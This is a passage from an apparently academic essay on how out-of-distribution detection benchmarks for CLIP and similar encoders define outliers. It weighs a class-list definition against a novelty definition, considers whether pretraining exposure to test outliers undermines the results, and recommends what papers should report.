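Almost all cases in the standard benchmarks are like the Labrador or the wolf. The wolf and the listed new breed are each in-distribution under one definition and out-of-distribution under the other, so whether a detector is right about either photograph depends on the definition.

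Papers often define the task by a list of class names, even when they motivate it by the need to detect novel objects. Miyai and colleagues' survey refers to the class names that the user provides in its definition, but its introduction describes a car that must alert the driver to objects "not seen during training". A more recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), defines the task as "identifying inputs different from the training distribution", but its methods include EOE, a detector that judges images against lists of names.

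### The case for ignoring pretraining

A deployed classifier can answer only with the names on its list. If somebody uploads a picture of a wolf to the dog-breed classifier, it will answer with a breed of dog, and the error matters just as much to the user if the encoder saw wolves during pretraining. Familiar outliers may even be more likely than unfamiliar ones. In their 2023 study of familiar outliers, Miyai and colleagues point out that malicious users of a web application can submit pictures from the web, the source of the pretraining data. A benchmark restricted to unfamiliar outliers would miss this case.

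In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) answer "a clear no" to the question of whether training on most of the web leaves a model with no outliers to worry about. They ran six image-text models, including CLIP, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and tested every image twice. The models first chose from all 1,000 class names. The researchers then removed the image's own class from the list, so any answer was wrong and a detector should have rejected it.

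CLIP classified 31,023 images correctly in the first pass. The detector had to accept those answers and reject all 50,000 from the second pass. With the largest softmax probability as the score, CLIP had an AUROC of 79.7%. At the threshold that kept 95% of the correct answers, 46.2% of the accepted answers were correct, which implies that the detector accepted about 69% of the answers it should have rejected. The strongest of the six models, LanguageBind, had an AUROC of 83.9% with the same score.

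This design also controls for exposure in a way the authors do not discuss. The same photographs appear in both passes, so CLIP is exactly as familiar with the outliers as with the images they came from. A score that measured only how familiar a photograph is would give it the same value both times. Suppose such a score even ranked every correctly classified photograph above every misclassified one. It would still tie or lose on the 62% of second-pass images that CLIP had classified correctly, and its AUROC could not exceed

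1 − 0.62 / 2 = 0.69

CLIP's 79.7% is above that ceiling, so its score depends on which names are on the list. Under the class-list definition, an image is an outlier only relative to a list, and the test measures a real ability that prior exposure to the image cannot supply.

A longer class list does not solve the problem either. A list of every possible class would leave no outliers, but Miller and colleagues found that the models misclassified more images as names were added. Their results support the class-list definition as a description of a practical problem that web-scale training has not removed. The results don't apply to objects absent from the models' training data, because ImageNet's classes are familiar ones.

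### The case for demanding novelty

Safety arguments tend to rely on the other definition, under which a novel object is something nobody prepared for. People worry less about a self-driving car meeting a wolf than about it meeting, for example, a kind of vehicle that first goes on sale next year. An engineer who cites a benchmark score as evidence that the car will detect such an object assumes that performance on familiar outliers carries over to new ones.

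The usual benchmark score is a poor guide to how well a detector handles new outliers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two detectors each wrongly accept 40% of familiar outliers, but one accepts 20% of new outliers and the other accepts 80%. If 5% of the outliers they meet in use are new to everyone, their overall error rates are 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 20% = 39% and 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 80% = 42%. A benchmark with no new outliers would give both a rate of 40%, and even monitoring in the field might miss the three-point difference. Yet the second detector is four times as likely to accept a new outlier, which is the kind of error behind the accidents that worry the engineer.

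Performance on unfamiliar outliers could be better or worse than the benchmark result, because in the experiments on familiar outliers, familiarity helped some combinations of encoder and detection score and hurt others.

Fort and colleagues' paper includes a test much closer to the novelty definition, although it uses DNA instead of images. Bacterial sequencing regularly picks up types that nobody has studied, which can make up 60% to 80% of real samples. The 2019 benchmark splits bacteria by date of discovery. Ten classes discovered before 2011 are ID, 60 discovered between 2011 and 2016 are used to choose the model, and 60 discovered after 2016 are the test outliers.

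Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in the 15% of characters they had hidden in unlabelled sequences, then trained it further to classify the ten ID classes. With the Mahalanobis score, its AUROC on the test outliers was 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for a convolutional network without pretraining. The pretraining data included unlabelled sequences from the 2011–2016 group, so it contained some outlier classes, but not the ones in the test.

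The gain from pretraining therefore cannot come from exposure to the test classes. Part of it could come from exposure to related bacteria, since bacteria share much of their DNA. The transformer also did better on test classes that were genetically further from the ID classes.

This is a stronger test of novelty than any of the CLIP benchmarks because the researchers controlled all of the pretraining data, and the discovery dates give reason to believe that the test classes were missing from it. CLIP's training data is private, so the nearest equivalent for images is to test on concepts that postdate it, as Luo and colleagues did.

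### Liznerski and colleagues' objection

In their 2022 paper on anomaly detection, Liznerski and colleagues call it "at least questionable" whether experiments with pretrained models are sound, because the pretraining data may overlap in meaning with the anomalies in the test. They grant that a detector built on such a model is technically still unsupervised, since it uses no knowledge of the test samples. But they worry that a high score might be spurious and fail to carry over to other data.

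Liznerski and colleagues answer this objection by reporting that Radford and colleagues at OpenAI removed the data that overlapped with the test tasks and saw only an insignificant average drop in performance, which suggests that results with CLIP are a reasonable measure of generalisation. This does not fully answer the objection, which concerns overlap in meaning, such as other photographs of the anomalous class, whereas OpenAI's check looked for duplicates of test images. Liznerski and colleagues seem to have been only partly satisfied, because they also warn readers about the trend and call for further research.

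Their own results show why they worried about other data. Given only the name of the normal class, CLIP had an average AUROC of 99.88% on 30 ImageNet classes, 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 97.1% on bird species. On MNIST's handwritten digits it scored 59.0%, while a small network trained from scratch on the normal digit scored 97.6%. Digits may be rarer than birds and dogs in CLIP's pretraining data, but the phrase "a photo of a" also suits them badly, so we cannot attribute the low score to a lack of exposure.

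### The same objection to vision-only encoders

Liznerski and colleagues raise the objection against pretrained models in general, not only those trained with language, and apply it to three vision-only methods in the same paper. They left these methods out of the ImageNet test because the underlying networks had trained on ImageNet, which would make the comparison unfair. They kept CLIP, although OpenAI had searched the web for the names of the same classes when collecting its training data. The difference is one of degree, since the vision-only networks had trained on ImageNet itself, with labels, while CLIP had trained on captioned web pictures.

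That standard would also rule out many of the baselines in the debate about CLIP, because they were trained on ImageNet-21k, which contains many of the outlier classes and is also part of DINOv2's training data. A critic who discounts CLIP's scores because of exposure can't treat DINOv2 as a clean comparison. All of these encoders are fair competitors under the class-list definition, but the novelty definition excludes them all.

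Researchers apply a novelty rule to training data they add themselves. When Liznerski and colleagues used ImageNet-22k as a source of training outliers, they first removed the classes of ImageNet-1k. Miyai and colleagues' survey proposes a form of zero-shot detection in which a method trains on images of some classes and is tested on others, and it recommends keeping the two groups dissimilar in meaning so that the setting stays valid. CLIP's pretraining, which very probably covers both groups, is exempt from this requirement. The exemption is practical, since nobody outside OpenAI can edit the data, but it means that researchers apply "zero-shot" strictly to the few thousand images they add and only loosely to the 400 million used in pretraining.

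### What a paper should report

Readers could tell the two claims apart if papers on outlier detection described the detector's inputs and the encoder's training history separately. The next table does this for five detectors.

| Detector | Names supplied | Task images supplied | Pretraining and extra training data | Exposure to the test outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM on CLIP | ID classes | None | WIT (private) | Very likely, not measured |
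| Fort and colleagues' CLIP detector | ID and outlier classes | None | WIT (private) | Very likely, not measured |
| ZOC | ID classes, plus generated candidates | None | WIT (private), COCO captions | Very likely, not measured |
| Nearest neighbour on DINOv2 | None | ID training images | LVD-142M (sources described) | Known for some outlier sets |
| Fort and colleagues' DNA model | None | Labelled ID sequences | ID sequences and the 2011–2016 validation set | None by date of discovery, though relatives are likely |

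The first three detectors are all "zero-shot" and built on CLIP, but the second is given the answer that the other two have to work out. The table should also list any images used to set the threshold.

A paper should report the name and version of the pretraining dataset, when its developers gathered it, and whether outsiders can inspect it. Knowing the date lets later researchers pick outliers that cannot have been in the data.

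Papers should report exposure separately for each outlier set, because it differs between satellite images and meadows. Each set needs separate entries for image overlap, concept exposure and domain exposure, along with how each was checked. For WIT, it is better to enter "unknown" than to cite OpenAI's duplicate check. Where possible, the main experiment should be repeated on a CLIP model trained on LAION or another public collection, so that counts of captions and images describe the model's own training data rather than a stand-in.

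With such counts, researchers could also report detection results separately for rare and common outlier classes, without further training. If AUROC stayed level as the classes became rarer, it would be more reasonable to expect similar performance on classes that are new to the model. A steady fall would be a reason to doubt this, although rare classes may also be harder for other reasons, as the classification studies found.

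MCM's results on the four standard outlier sets support the claim that it rejects many images outside the class list without needing in-distribution images. Showing that it detects unknown objects would require testing it on outliers that are demonstrably missing from the pretraining data.
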